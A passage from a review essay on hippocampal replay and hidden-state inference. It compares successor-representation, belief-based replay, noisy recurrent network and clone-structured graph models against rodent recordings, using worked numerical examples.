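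The second comparison used recordings from rodents searching for three hidden food items whose locations changed between sessions. As the animals learned the new locations, their hippocampal activity flickered between an old and a new pattern, and the new one gradually replaced the old one. The correlation between trial number and this shift was 0.95 in the animals, 0.90 in the model with inferred maps, 0.78 with a single map, 0.75 with generalised policy improvement and −0.03 with equal weights. The single-map model also shifted towards the new pattern, but less steadily.

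Madarasz and Behrens do not report fitting the model's settings to either set of recordings, but both effects were already known, so the model explained them after the fact. Confirming its untested predictions would provide stronger evidence. The model predicts that flickering becomes faster when an animal is less sure of the rewards, and that animals that experience more varied rewards form more maps. The weights might be found in the orbitofrontal cortex, where earlier studies of people reported signals of this kind.

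### When the context arrives as an input

Place fields also reorganise when objects or rewards move. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, explain this through the signals that reach the hippocampus. Their model receives grid-cell activity from the medial entorhinal cortex and activity related to objects or rewards from the lateral entorhinal cortex. A first layer looks for a few active neurons that together can reconstruct the input. If e is the input, A the matrix of connection weights and h the layer's activity, which cannot be negative, the layer minimises

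‖e − Ah‖² + β Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity. The resulting neurons have compact place fields. A second layer learns successor features of their activity by the TD rule. When the lateral inputs change, so do the place fields and the predictions built on them.

On a simulated four-metre track, place fields crowded around the reward. When the reward moved two metres, the crowding moved with it, and some cells fired near the reward in both locations, like the reward cells that Gauthier and Tank recorded. In a square arena, fields clustered around four objects. Fields in the second layer also stretched against the direction of travel, with their centre of mass 13 centimetres from their peak on average, compared with 3 centimetres in the first layer. When Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki computed values from the first layer alone, the agent learned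 more slowly and moved aimlessly when far from the reward.

The modellers took the spacing of the grid cells and the shapes of the object and reward signals from recordings. Place fields were likely to crowd near the objects and the reward because 600 of the model's inputs already responded near one or the other. When the modellers removed the object signals, the place fields spread evenly. The backward stretch of the fields depends less on the inputs, because it appeared with spatial signals alone and only in the layer that learned to predict. Other researchers had published all these findings before the model reproduced them.

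It also never has to infer the context, because the modellers move the reward signals along with the reward. *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* (2024) adds this step with an associative memory, a network that settles into one of several stored patterns when it receives part of one. The network can distinguish contexts with the same external stimuli, and prediction errors cause hippocampal activity to reorganise. The pattern it settles into is again a best guess, so an agent that relied on it alone would treat a context with a probability of 0.55 much like one with 0.95.

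## What could replay do when the world is uncertain?

Madarasz and Behrens's agent infers its context from real rewards and uses replay only to keep its stored maps accurate. Other researchers give replay a larger role in handling hidden states. Vértes and Sahani propose that an animal learns to infer its state by practising on replayed sequences. Antonov and Dayan propose that it uses replay to work out which uncertainties are worth resolving. Replay may also arise without serving a purpose, since it appears spontaneously in networks of noisy neurons that learn to track a hidden position.

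### Practising inference on simulated paths

An animal rarely finds out whether its guess about a hidden state was right, so Vértes and Sahani's agent trains its recognition model on simulated sequences during a sleep phase. If replay supplies these sequences in the brain, it would train recognition before it helped with planning, because the agent needs reasonable beliefs before it can learn how hidden states follow one another.

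Training on simulated visits would correct errors in the recognition model that replaying stored experience would leave in place. In the example of the two identical corridors, the correct belief in A after a smell is 0.7. Suppose the recognition model gives 0.9. The agent's memory of a visit holds the smell and the belief it had at the time, 0.9, so training on that memory changes nothing. In a simulated visit, the agent knows the true corridor, so training on many such visits would bring the model's output back to 0.7.

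Simulation can only make the agent's beliefs agree with its internal model. If the model's probabilities of a noticeable smell were wrongly set to 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, simulated visits would confirm the belief of 0.9. Memory can also do better than this example suggests, because an agent that later found food, which only A contains, could label the earlier smell as A and learn from that. Vértes and Sahani's agent never revises a belief in hindsight, but a brain that did could train its inference on ordinary memories.

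Vértes and Sahani cite as evidence replay that follows paths the animal never took. In *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion*, Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019) let four rats chase food pellets around a circular arena 1.2 metres wide. The rats then rested in a separate box while the researchers recorded from 100 to 383 hippocampal neurons at once in each animal. Most earlier studies had used narrow tracks, where rats repeat the same few runs. A foraging rat repeats routes much less often, so its hippocampus has few fixed paths to store.

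The researchers decoded between 238 and 693 replay events per rat. Within an event, the distance between two decoded positions grew with the square root of the time between them, as in a random walk. The rats' own paths did not follow this pattern, so the events were not copies of earlier runs. Each event kept a fairly steady pace, but the pace differed widely between events.

The match with Vértes and Sahani's model is looser than it appears. Their simulated agent moved at random, so an accurate internal model of its movements would generate random walks. But the rats did not move at random, so an accurate model of their movements should generate paths like theirs.

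A cruder internal model could explain the difference. Suppose a rat usually keeps its heading and crosses the middle of the arena equally often in every direction. A model whose states include heading would simulate long, fairly straight runs. If the states are only positions, the model can't keep track of heading, so every direction is equally likely at each step from the middle, and the simulated path is a random walk. Near a wall, some directions are more likely than others. This fits Stella and colleagues' finding that the first step of a replay had no preferred direction in the centre of the arena and some preference near the edge, although any random walk inside walls would show the same pattern.

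Memory can also produce random walks if the brain stores single steps and strings them together in new ways. This happened in Diekmann and Cheng's model when every stored step had the same strength, to represent uniform exploration. The agent had experienced each step, even though the whole path was new. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* treats replay in general as the reactivation of memories by context, while listing many ways replay departs from recent experience, including new paths, reversed order and a bias towards salient events. Replay of a path the animal never took is therefore poor evidence that its brain is simulating.

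Not all replay is a random walk. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* examined events from one-dimensional environments. About 45 per cent of ripple events in awake animals and 15 per cent in later sleep had substantial sequential structure, and these moved about ten times as fast as the animal usually ran. Unlike a pure random walk, a considerable proportion of events drifted steadily in one direction. Either memories of repeated runs along a track or an internal model that included the direction of travel would explain the drift.

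A better test would look for simulated observations, because the recognition model has to learn from states and observations together. When place cells replay a path, sensory areas should show activity for the sights and smells along it, including combinations the animal has never encountered. Stella and colleagues recorded only from the hippocampus, so their data cannot show whether this happens.

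Experimenters could also make the landmarks in a familiar maze harder to tell apart without changing its routes or rewards. The animal would then have to relearn what each sight implies about its position. If replay trains inference, blocking it during this relearning should make the animal worse at working out where it is, even if it still runs well-marked routes as before. If replay preserves or plans routes, blocking it should make the animal worse at running the routes themselves.

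### Planning what to find out

Mattar and Daw's priority rule, Gain times Need, assumes that the agent knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan keep the product but apply it to beliefs. Their agent builds a tree with its present belief at the root. Each possible action leads to the beliefs it might produce, and further actions lead on from those. To replay an action at one belief, the agent updates its value from the values of the beliefs that could follow, each weighted by its probability. The priority of an update is the amount by which it raises the value of the present belief:

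priority = Σ Need(b) × Gain(b), summed over the beliefs b that the update affects.

Gain and Need are defined as before, but for a belief b instead of a state. Need(b), for example, is the expected discounted number of times the agent will hold belief b under its old policy. This lets the agent value information. Vértes and Sahani's linear value function could not represent the benefit of listening at the two doors, but here each belief in the tree has its own value, so a belief that helps the agent choose can be worth more than one that does not.

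Antonov and Dayan start with a gambling machine with two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The agent knows that the second arm pays with probability 0.51. It knows nothing about the first, so it treats every payoff probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.50. Based on these averages alone, it should always pull the second arm.

One pull of the uncertain arm would change the agent's belief, however. By Bayes' rule, a win raises that arm's expected payoff to 2/3 and a loss lowers it to 1/3. After a win the agent can stay with the arm, and after a loss it can return to the known one. Take γ to be 0.9, so that an expected payoff of p on every pull is worth 10p. The belief after a win is then worth 6.67 and the belief after a loss 5.10, and trying the uncertain arm is worth

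0.50 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6.67 + 0.5 × 5.10) = 5.80.

Pulling the known arm is worth 5.10. If the agent currently pulls the known arm, replaying the uncertain one makes it switch, for a Gain of 0.70. Need is 1 because the agent already holds this belief. An agent that treated the 0.50 estimate as certain would value the uncertain arm at 0.50 + 0.9 × 5.10 = 5.09, so it would not switch, and the same update would have no Gain.

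Need works differently in this tree than in a maze. Each pull of the uncertain arm adds information, so the agent never returns to an earlier belief, and Need for a later belief is the discounted probability of ever reaching it. If the agent pulls the uncertain arm with probability 0.2, Need for the belief after a win is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. If replay raises the probability of pulling the arm to 0.8, Need rises to 0.36, and updates further down the branch become more worthwhile.

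An agent that never pulled the uncertain arm would give these later beliefs no Need, so it would never replay the updates that might change its mind. Antonov and Dayan avoid this by having the agent choose with some randomness, which gives every belief in the tree a little Need. In one simulation that looked three pulls ahead, the agent made five updates and came to prefer the uncertain arm. It then stopped because no further update was worth more than a fixed threshold, which represents what the agent loses by spending time on thought.

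### A shortcut that might be open

Exploration can take longer in a maze, since the agent may have to walk a long way to find something out. Antonov and Dayan modelled their maze on Tolman's, with three corridors of different lengths that join a common stem leading to the food. The agent always knows its position but may not know whether a barrier blocks a corridor. It can find out only by walking up to the barrier from below and trying to pass.

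Antonov and Dayan first ran an agent that used Mattar and Daw's original rule. For 2,000 moves, only the longest corridor led to the food. The agent tried the barrier at the top of the central corridor, found it closed, and learned the long route. They then removed that barrier without signaling the change and gave the agent another 2,000 moves. It kept to the long route and earned less than it could have.

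Replay helped keep the agent on the long route. After a failed attempt to cross the barrier, its model recorded the way as closed and did not allow for this to change. A replayed step through the barrier therefore led nowhere and could not improve the agent's choices, while replay of the long route kept strengthening an outdated habit. Some random choices were not enough to correct this, because the agent had to make several unusual moves in a row to reach the barrier again.

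To remedy this, Sutton had proposed in his early work on Dyna that each action receive a bonus that grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried it. The bonus would eventually send the agent back to the barrier. But it grows for every neglected action, so it would also send the agent into dead ends. Its size also does not depend on whether the agent could use what it might discover.

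The belief-based agent also considers what it would do with the answer. In Antonov and Dayan's simulation, its belief gave the central barrier an expected probability of 7/9, or about 0.78, of being open. A simplified corridor shows how replay turns this belief into a plan. Let A be the entrance, B the middle and C the position just below the barrier, with γ at 0.9. The position beyond the barrier is worth 8. The long route is worth 4 from A, and so 3.6 from B and 3.2 from C, because the agent has to walk back first. At C, trying the barrier is worth

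0.9 × (0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 3.2) = 6.2.

This beats turning back, so replaying the attempt has Gain. Once C is worth 6.2, walking on from B is worth 5.6, which beats 3.6. That in turn makes entering the corridor from A worth 5.1, which beats 4. Replay therefore runs in reverse from the barrier to the agent, as it did in the full simulation, and the agent sets off to check the barrier.

If the barrier turns out to be open, the increase in value spreads backwards in the same way. If it is closed, the agent has to lower the values that led it there, and single-step replay can fail to do this. Updating A alone changes nothing, because the calculation uses B's old value of 5.6. Updating B first would help, but the agent is at C, where a different update may have a higher priority. It can raise the value of stepping back to B from 3.2 to 0.9 × 5.6, or about 5.1, which makes the agent more likely to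 leave the dead end. But this update also uses B's old value, which came from the chance of passing the barrier. If the agent now updates the step from B to C, it gets 0.9 × 5.1, or about 4.6. That is still higher than 3.6, so its preference at B stays the same. The values of B and C keep each other too high, and from A the corridor still looks better than the long route.

Antonov and Dayan solve this by scoring a whole sequence of updates at once. Suppose the agent has made no updates yet and considers updating B and then A. The value of walking on from B falls to 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.9, so the agent would turn back there, for a Gain of 0.7. The value of entering the corridor from A then falls to 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.2, so the agent would choose the long route, for a Gain of 0.8. The second Gain exists only because of the first update, so a rule that scores one step at a time cannot count it in advance.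 Scoring the whole sequence counts both Gains, each weighted by its Need.

| Position | Value of the long route | Value of heading for the barrier, before the trip | The same value after finding it closed and replaying the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (entrance) | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| B (middle) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| C (below the barrier) | 3.2 | 6.2 | 0 |

In the full maze, single-step replay left the agent's values too high along the corridor, whereas sequence replay corrected them all the way back to the start. But sequence replay requires a much larger search. With three actions at each step, there are 59,049 possible ten-step sequences. Antonov and Dayan excluded sequences that revisit a position and set the maximum length to the distance between the start and the barrier. Their program therefore had information about where a sequence should end, and they leave open how a brain would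 find good sequences or know when to stop. They suggest that the short duration of ripples may limit sequence length.

### How well the exploration account fits animals

The closest match with recordings comes from a 2015 experiment by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. Rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze to a transparent barrier and could see food in one of the two arms beyond it. During the rest that followed, their place cells replayed paths through that arm more often than expected by chance, although the rats had never entered it. They did not detectably replay the other arm. Antonov and Dayan's agent did the same, because it assigned some probability to getting through the barrier, so planning a route to the food could increase its expected reward.

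This supports the idea that replay can serve a trip the animal has not yet made, but the role of uncertainty is less clear. The modellers assumed that the rats were unsure about the barrier, but nobody measured whether they were. An animal that expected the barrier to be gone next time would have the same reason to replay the arm. Stella and colleagues, by contrast, studied rats that rested before entering a new arena. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of ripple events seemed to depict that arena, no more than in shuffled data. A planning account would not predict such replay, since the rats had never seen the arena and knew of no reward in it.

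The theory may also explain why replay in Gillespie and colleagues' rats favoured places they had not visited recently. If a rat becomes less sure of a place the longer it stays away, it has more to learn by returning, so replaying the way there may have more Gain. But the rat should then tend to return, and in those recordings replay did not predict the next choice.

Testing Antonov and Dayan's other predictions requires new experiments. If experimenters vary how often a barrier is open, replay should change with the animal's uncertainty about the barrier. When the barrier is worth checking, replay should run in reverse from the barrier to the animal, and the animal should then visit the barrier. As an animal learns a stable maze, its replay should come to match the pattern that Mattar and Daw's rule predicts. Sequence replay should matter most where shortcuts open and close, because good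 and bad positions are then close together.

In another simulation, barriers closed both ends of a stretch of corridor, but the agent was unsure whether either was open. It replayed a path through the stretch as if it had already found the first barrier open. Antonov and Dayan suggest that a brain might use splitter cells to distinguish such imagined beliefs from its current one. If so, researchers who use the standard method of decoding replay from an animal's current place fields could miss these predicted events.

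In all the maze simulations, the agent knew exactly where it was. The equations allow for an uncertain position, but the program benefits greatly from a known one. It stores a long-run value for each position and uses these values wherever the tree ends. It also reduces the agent's future knowledge of each barrier to three cases: its present belief, certainty that the barrier is open, and certainty that it is closed. An agent that might be in any of 100 places would have no single stored value to use, and each new observation could shift its belief in a different way. The simulations therefore show how replay could help an animal explore when it is unsure of the layout, but they don't test the harder case where it is unsure of its own position.

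### Replay without a purpose

Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, show that a network can produce replay without being trained to. Their network receives only an animal's velocity and has to produce the activity that place cells would have at the animal's true position. It must therefore compute the hidden position by adding up movements. Its neurons are also noisy, and errors carry over from one step to the next unless the network removes them.

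The network thus has to update its estimate for each movement and clean up its own noise. Let r be the list of its firing rates, p(r) the frequency of each pattern of rates during waking activity, and σ² the variance of the noise. For a short time step Δt, Krishna and colleagues derive an approximately optimal update:

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + (change due to movement) + noise.

The gradient ∇log p(r) is the direction in which patterns become more common fastest. When the network is in a pattern it rarely uses, noise is the most likely cause, so the best correction is to move the network towards more common patterns.

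When the animal rests, the movement term disappears, leaving only the pull and the noise. Together they perform Langevin sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The noise makes activity wander, while the pull keeps it among familiar patterns. If the variance of the noise doubles during rest, the network spends the same share of its time in each pattern as it did when the animal was awake.

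A single neuron shows why the doubling matters. Suppose its waking activity x follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 4. The pull towards zero is then σ²x/4. With doubled noise, the spreading and the pull balance at a variance of 4, as in waking. Without the doubling, they balance at a variance of 2, so activity at rest keeps the same bell shape but stays closer to zero. Replay can therefore appear even if the noise is not exactly doubled.

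Simulated networks behaved much as the mathematics predicts. After training on movement through a square space, a network without input produced smooth paths that covered the space, though a little less evenly than waking paths did. When the simulated animal had spent its time in a ring around the centre, the paths produced without input also stayed in the ring. Networks trained to track head direction gave similar results.

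In a control experiment, networks trained without noise also revisited familiar positions at rest, probably because training alone made them return to the patterns they had used. But each of their resting paths covered less ground, and adding noise produced erratic jumps. Training with noise therefore seems to matter more for making replay smooth and wide-ranging than for producing it at all.

The theory predicts which positions a resting network visits and how often, but not in what order. When Krishna and colleagues trained a network on head turns that were mostly anticlockwise, its resting activity partly kept that bias but sometimes reversed direction. They propose using the order of positions to distinguish their account from replay by a generative model, which simulates experience and should therefore reproduce its step-by-step transitions. By this standard, Stella and colleagues' results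 favour the by-product account over an accurate simulation, because the replay was a random walk and the rats' movement was not, though a simulation that tracks only position would also fit the results.

If resting activity samples waking patterns, replay should also begin more often in places where the rat had spent more time, but Stella and colleagues found no such relation in the same recordings. This is only weak evidence against the theory. The rats had covered the arena quite evenly, and the starting points of replay were also spread quite evenly, so there was little variation in which to detect a relation.

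### Wandering further and faster

Other networks learn to predict what they will sense next. *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* (Levenstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this one task can account for both the hippocampal map and replay. According to a summary of a talk at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, their networks produced paths offline with statistics like those of waking movement and replayed recently experienced locations. The researchers could also steer the paths with an artificial head-direction signal, so another brain area could in principle use such a signal to direct replay towards places it needs to evaluate.

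Some real replay can run much faster than movement and link places that the animal never visited in one trip, and random sampling alone imitates this poorly. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026) study how to add these features in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*. They also question the assumption that p(r) stays fixed. An animal on its way to a goal is likely to be near the start early in the trip and near the goal later, so the ideal pull changes with time. They show that this pull is hard to learn even for simple paths, and that networks learn to track position better if their activity leaks away by a constant fraction at each step.

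To make replay explore, they used adaptation, in which a neuron's recent activity suppresses its present activity, as Levenstein and colleagues had done before. Adaptation drives the network out of patterns it would otherwise settle into. In a simulated T-maze, waking paths ran from the start to the end of one arm and stopped, whereas replay with adaptation could continue to the other arm. But adaptation slowed replay in most tasks, because it pushed activity away from the ends of the paths.

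Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues made replay faster by giving the network momentum. At each step it keeps part of its previous change, v, and adds the new one:

v ← (1 − λ)v + (the change the network would otherwise make).

The friction λ lies between 0 and 1, and at λ = 1 there is no momentum. If the network kept changing by 1 in the same direction, v would build up to 1/λ, so a friction of 0.5 would double the speed. In this idealised case, the roughly twentyfold compression seen in early rat recordings would need a friction of 0.05. In the simulations, replay with momentum reached the ends of its paths sooner than waking activity did. Momentum also offset the slowing caused by adaptation and, on average, increased the number of places replay visited. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) continues this work.

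Real neurons adapt, but the biological basis of momentum is uncertain. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that momentum could come from synapses that strengthen briefly with use or from the slow action of NMDA receptors, and they treat it as a first approximation to either. They added adaptation and momentum after training and chose the strength of each, so the simulations show that these mechanisms can produce fast, exploratory replay, but not that the hippocampus relies on them.

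Recordings give adaptation some indirect support. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* compared replay in the same animals during a spatial memory task and during the sleep that followed. Replay spread more widely while the animals were awake, which suggests that the random walks in Stella and colleagues' resting rats reflect brain state as well as the foraging task. In a model network, changing the strength of adaptation alone reproduced the difference between widely spreading replay and random walks.

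The by-product account explains the effects of reward less well. In Krishna and colleagues' theory, a reward can change replay only by changing where the animal spends its time. But in Ambrose and colleagues' rats, the size of the reward affected reverse replay and hardly affected forward replay. If a network merely samples its waking patterns, there is no reason to expect this difference. Gain explains it directly, so some process must at least bias the sampling, even if the sampling itself is a by-product.

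Activity that arises as a by-product could still be useful. Vértes and Sahani left open how neurons could draw sample paths from an internal model, and a noisy network that tracks position would supply such paths without an additional mechanism. But these samples might train the recognition model badly, because they visit the right places in the wrong order. Suppose a rat on a track always moves one position to the right, and what it now sees fits the positions to the left and right of its previous one equally well. The rat should conclude that it is on the right, but a recognition model trained on random walks would give each side a probability of 0.5. Replay therefore has to preserve how the animal moves, as well as where it has been, to train inference correctly.

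## Do hippocampal recordings show hidden states being inferred?

If the hippocampus infers hidden states, learning should change how it responds to places that look the same. An animal new to a task has no reason to treat two identical stretches of wall differently, so the same neurons should fire at both. Once it has learned that they lead to different outcomes, different neurons should fire at each. To observe this change, researchers have to follow the same neurons throughout training, as Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) did in 11 mice (*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*).

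### Two tracks that differ in one cue

Each head-fixed mouse ran on a floating ball while screens showed a virtual corridor 230 centimetres long. The walls were mostly plain grey, with an indicator cue early on, followed by a near and a far reward zone, each with its own pattern. On each trial the indicator had one of two designs, which showed whether licking in the near or the far zone would bring water. Licking in the wrong place carried no penalty. The two kinds of trial otherwise looked identical, so the mouse had to remember a cue it could no longer see, as in the T-maze with a light.

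The mice typically passed through four overlapping stages. They first licked all along the track, then mainly in both reward zones. Next they learned to stop licking after receiving water, and finally they licked only around the correct zone. These four patterns explained about 37 per cent of the variance in licking.

Meanwhile, the researchers imaged thousands of neurons in CA1 and tracked an average of 3,954 per mouse across sessions. They measured how strongly the population's activity at one place correlated with its activity at another. In most mice, activity in the different grey stretches of a single track was moderately similar at first but much more distinct by the third session. Activity just before the far zone then came to differ between near and far trials, and activity just before the near zone generally did so last.

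This order is consistent with the mice's licking. To stop licking after drinking, a mouse must treat the approach to the far zone differently depending on whether it has already had water. To skip the near zone on far trials, it must also tell near trials from far trials as it approaches the near zone, using only the indicator. However, the order is an average across mice, and some had quite distinct activity from the start.

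In most mice, activity at the beginnings of the two tracks stayed similar, as did activity at the ends. A mouse cannot know the trial type before it sees the indicator, and after the far zone the trial type no longer matters. Between the beginning and end of the tracks, many neurons that had fired in several grey stretches began firing in fewer of them, and others became splitter cells. Sun and colleagues call them "state cells" because their firing depends on the task as well as the place.

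### Several hidden copies of one observation

The clone-structured causal graph (CSCG) model matched these changes best. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) had proposed it as a theory of how the hippocampus tells identical sights apart.

A CSCG is a hidden Markov model, a standard description of a sequence in which unseen states produce what the agent observes. It sets aside several hidden states, called clones, for each observation. A clone always produces its own observation and no other, so the model only has to learn how clones follow one another. It keeps one table of transition probabilities for each action, because walking forward and turning left may lead from the same clone to different places. If x is the observation, a the action and z the clone, the probability of a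 sequence is

P(x₁, …, x_N | a₁, …, a_N₋₁) = Σ P(z₁) P(z₂|z₁, a₁) … P(z_N|z_N₋₁, a_N₋₁),

summed over every sequence of clones that matches the observations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, describe this as learning the transition probabilities of a POMDP whose observation probabilities are already known.

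After each move, the agent updates its belief over clones by applying the transition table for that action, removing every clone that does not match the new observation, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with observation probabilities of 0 and 1.

The model learns its tables by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current tables to calculate how probable each clone was at every moment of a recorded sequence. The maximisation step counts the transitions, weighted by those probabilities, and turns the counts into new tables.

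Suppose cue A always leads to a grey zone and then water, while cue B leads to an identical grey zone and then a bare wall. The grey zone has two clones, G1 and G2. The tables start slightly off balance, so that A leads to G1 with probability 0.6 and B leads to G1 with probability 0.4. Each clone leads to water half the time. On a trial with cue A, the probability that the grey zone was G1 is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

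On a trial with cue B, it is 0.4. If both trials are equally common, 60 per cent of the visits to G1 end in water, so the new table gives that transition a probability of 0.6. For G2 it is 0.4. In the second round, the probability of G1 on a trial with cue A is therefore

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69.

The third round gives 0.84, the fourth 0.96 and the fifth 0.998. The model now distinguishes the two grey zones, although their appearance has not changed. The overlap between the beliefs that follow A and B, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.08 after the fourth round. An overlap of 0 would make them orthogonal, in the sense used in the title of the mouse study. If both clones had started exactly equal, every round would have given 0.5, so the model needs uneven starting values.

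The water arrives after the grey zone, but it helps determine which clone represents the grey zone on that trial. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) contrasts this with filtering, in which an agent updates its belief only as new observations arrive. A brain that used later observations to learn in this way would have to revise what it had inferred about a trial after the outcome.

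### Which models learn in the same order

Sun and colleagues gave their models a simplified version of the task, with one symbol for each 10 centimetres of track. Their CSCG had 100 clones per symbol. It needed no separate actions because they assumed the mouse always ran forward at a fixed speed. They compared it with several neural networks, most of which they trained to predict the next symbol.

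| Model | Distinct activity for the two trial types after training | Same order of separation as in mice |
|---|---|---|
| CSCG | yes | yes |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | yes | no |
| Recurrent network with strong competition between units | yes | no |
| Recurrent network without that competition | no | not applicable |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory | only if training penalised similar activity | not reported |
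| Transformer, the architecture behind most language models | no | not applicable |

The networks without distinct activity still predicted the next symbol accurately. A network with hundreds of units can predict well even if its activity differs only along the few dimensions its output uses. Because accurate prediction doesn't require orthogonal activity, finding it in the mice helps in choosing between models. The order of learning narrows the choice further. In the other models that reached the final code, activity before the near zone often separated before activity before the far zone, or at the same time.

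Of the models Sun and colleagues tested, only the CSCG matched the mice. They did not test a successor representation, so their comparison gives no direct evidence against one. They mention it only in their discussion, where they note that it requires predefined states.

The match also depends on how the researchers coded the water. Mice see a reward zone and taste the water at almost the same time, but the model takes one symbol at a time. In the main simulations, the visual symbol came first. When the researchers put the water first, the CSCG reached the same final graph but often separated the approach to the near zone before the approach to the far zone, unlike the mice. A likely reason is that the water symbol now came directly after the first approach and no longer directly before the second. The final code is therefore a more robust result than the learning order, although it was the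 learning order that singled out the CSCG.

A model that learned its own symbols would not need such choices. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) built one by rewriting the CSCG so that it could be trained with gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, instead of expectation maximisation. It joined the CSCG to a network that compresses each image into one of a few discrete codes, so errors in predicting the sequence could also improve the coding of the images.

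They tested the model in four grid worlds with 16 to 87 places. Each place showed a handwritten digit, with a fresh image at every visit, and many places shared a digit. The model recovered every true connection between places, but its raw transition table also contained many weak false ones. At the lowest threshold, only 16 to 44 per cent of the listed connections were real. When the researchers kept only connections that the model's most probable path used repeatedly, the share rose to 95 to 100 per cent. They had to fix the number of clones in advance, and the worlds never changed. The work shows that a CSCG can start from images, but not that it would learn in the same order as mice. Gradient descent may alter that order, since Sun and colleagues suggest that expectation maximisation is one reason for the CSCG's success.

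*Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* objects that expectation maximisation is not biologically plausible. Defenders of the CSCG reply that spike-timing-dependent plasticity can approximate it. The spiking network in the mouse study used a local rule of this kind and reached the final code, but did not reproduce the order in which the code developed. The algorithm that matches the course of learning is therefore the one that is harder to implement in neurons. The rival model in *Modeling flexible behavior*, which adds hidden contexts after prediction errors, reproduces splitter cells and lap-counting cells without requiring the relevant length of history to be set in advance.

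### Finding states and predicting from them

A CSCG infers states from sequences, and a successor representation uses states for reinforcement learning. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* divides recent hippocampal models into these two groups. An agent could do both jobs by learning its successor matrix M over clones instead of observations. Passlack and MacAskill's cue-based agent does something similar with contexts.

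The mouse recordings rule out the simple version of the theory in which CA1 holds a successor representation over current observations. In that version, the identical grey stretches before a reward zone would share a single row of M, so activity there could never come to differ between trial types. A successor representation over inferred states avoids this problem, but it predicts different firing from a CSCG because each cell would also fire in states that lead to its own.

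The difference should be largest where two tracks are about to merge. Suppose two clones represent the same stretch on near and far trials, and both tracks enter the same states m steps later. If each state has only one successor and no state repeats, each clone's row of M contains 1, γ, γ² and so on, and the two rows match from step m onwards. Their overlap, again measured as a cosine, is then γ²ᵐ.

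In the 10-centimetre coding, the last grey segment before the far zone is three steps from the shared end of the track, and the last one before the near zone is eight steps away. With γ at 0.9 per step, a successor representation over inferred states gives near and far trials an overlap of 0.53 before the far zone and 0.19 before the near zone. A CSCG that assigns all probability to one state gives an overlap of 0 at both places. In the mice, activity became nearly orthogonal at both, first before the far zone and later before the near zone. This counts against a successor representation in CA1 with such a long horizon. With γ at 0.5, both overlaps are below 0.02, so a short-range successor representation would be hard to distinguish from a CSCG in these data.

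In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) make a broader case for clones. Animals cannot sense their coordinates, so they must work out where they are from a sequence of sights and movements. A clone that responds to a particular sequence will usually be active in one part of a room, so it looks like a place cell when researchers plot its activity on a floor plan. In this account, the place field is a summary made by the experimenter that the animal never has to compute.

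When a familiar room is stretched, some place fields split into two peaks, each at its old distance from one wall. In recordings from rats, cells fired at the left peak when the rat moved right and at the right peak when it moved left. The CSCG reproduces this because a rat leaving the left wall has gone through the familiar sequence of observations when it reaches the old distance from that wall. A model based only on distances to walls does not explain the effect of direction.

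Raju and colleagues also model an experiment by Duvelle and colleagues, in which locking doors hardly changed rats' place fields even though the rats changed their routes. In a CSCG, the connections between clones store which places are linked, while a clone's activity depends on what the agent has recently observed and done. A locked door looks the same as an unlocked one and removes only a few of the sequences that lead to each place. When Raju and colleagues closed the doors in the model's transition tables, the model planned new routes but its place fields stayed the same. A successor representation changes more readily, because M itself depends on the connections. Because the tables were changed by hand, the simulation does not explain how a rat learns that a door is locked.

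Place fields that stretch backward favour the successor representation over a clone model. A clone of a grey wall cannot be active while the animal clearly sees a different pattern, so its field should not extend back into the patterned section. A successor cell should start firing while the animal is still passing the pattern on its way to the grey wall. Recordings from a track with sharply different sections could test this, especially after many runs in one direction.

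As another test, Raju and colleagues predict wider place fields in a room with a checkerboard floor than in one with a random floor pattern, because similar sequences recur all over the checkerboard. A successor representation over known positions predicts no difference if the animal moves the same way in both rooms. A successor representation over inferred states could also produce wider fields on the checkerboard, because those states would be less distinct.

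When rats moved between two identical rooms, their place fields repeated if the rooms faced the same way but not if they faced opposite ways. The CSCG's fields repeated in both cases. They became largely distinct only when Raju and colleagues retrained the model with an asymmetric connection between the rooms or gave it a head-direction signal. Most of the other findings the model reproduces were known before the simulations, as were many that the successor representation reproduces.

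The two codes could also be in different areas. If CA1 supplies the inferred state and the subiculum holds the successor features, as *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* proposes, then in the mouse task, subicular activity on near and far trials should become more alike as the tracks approach their shared end, while CA1 activity on the two trial types should stay distinct.

### Inference or a trace of the past

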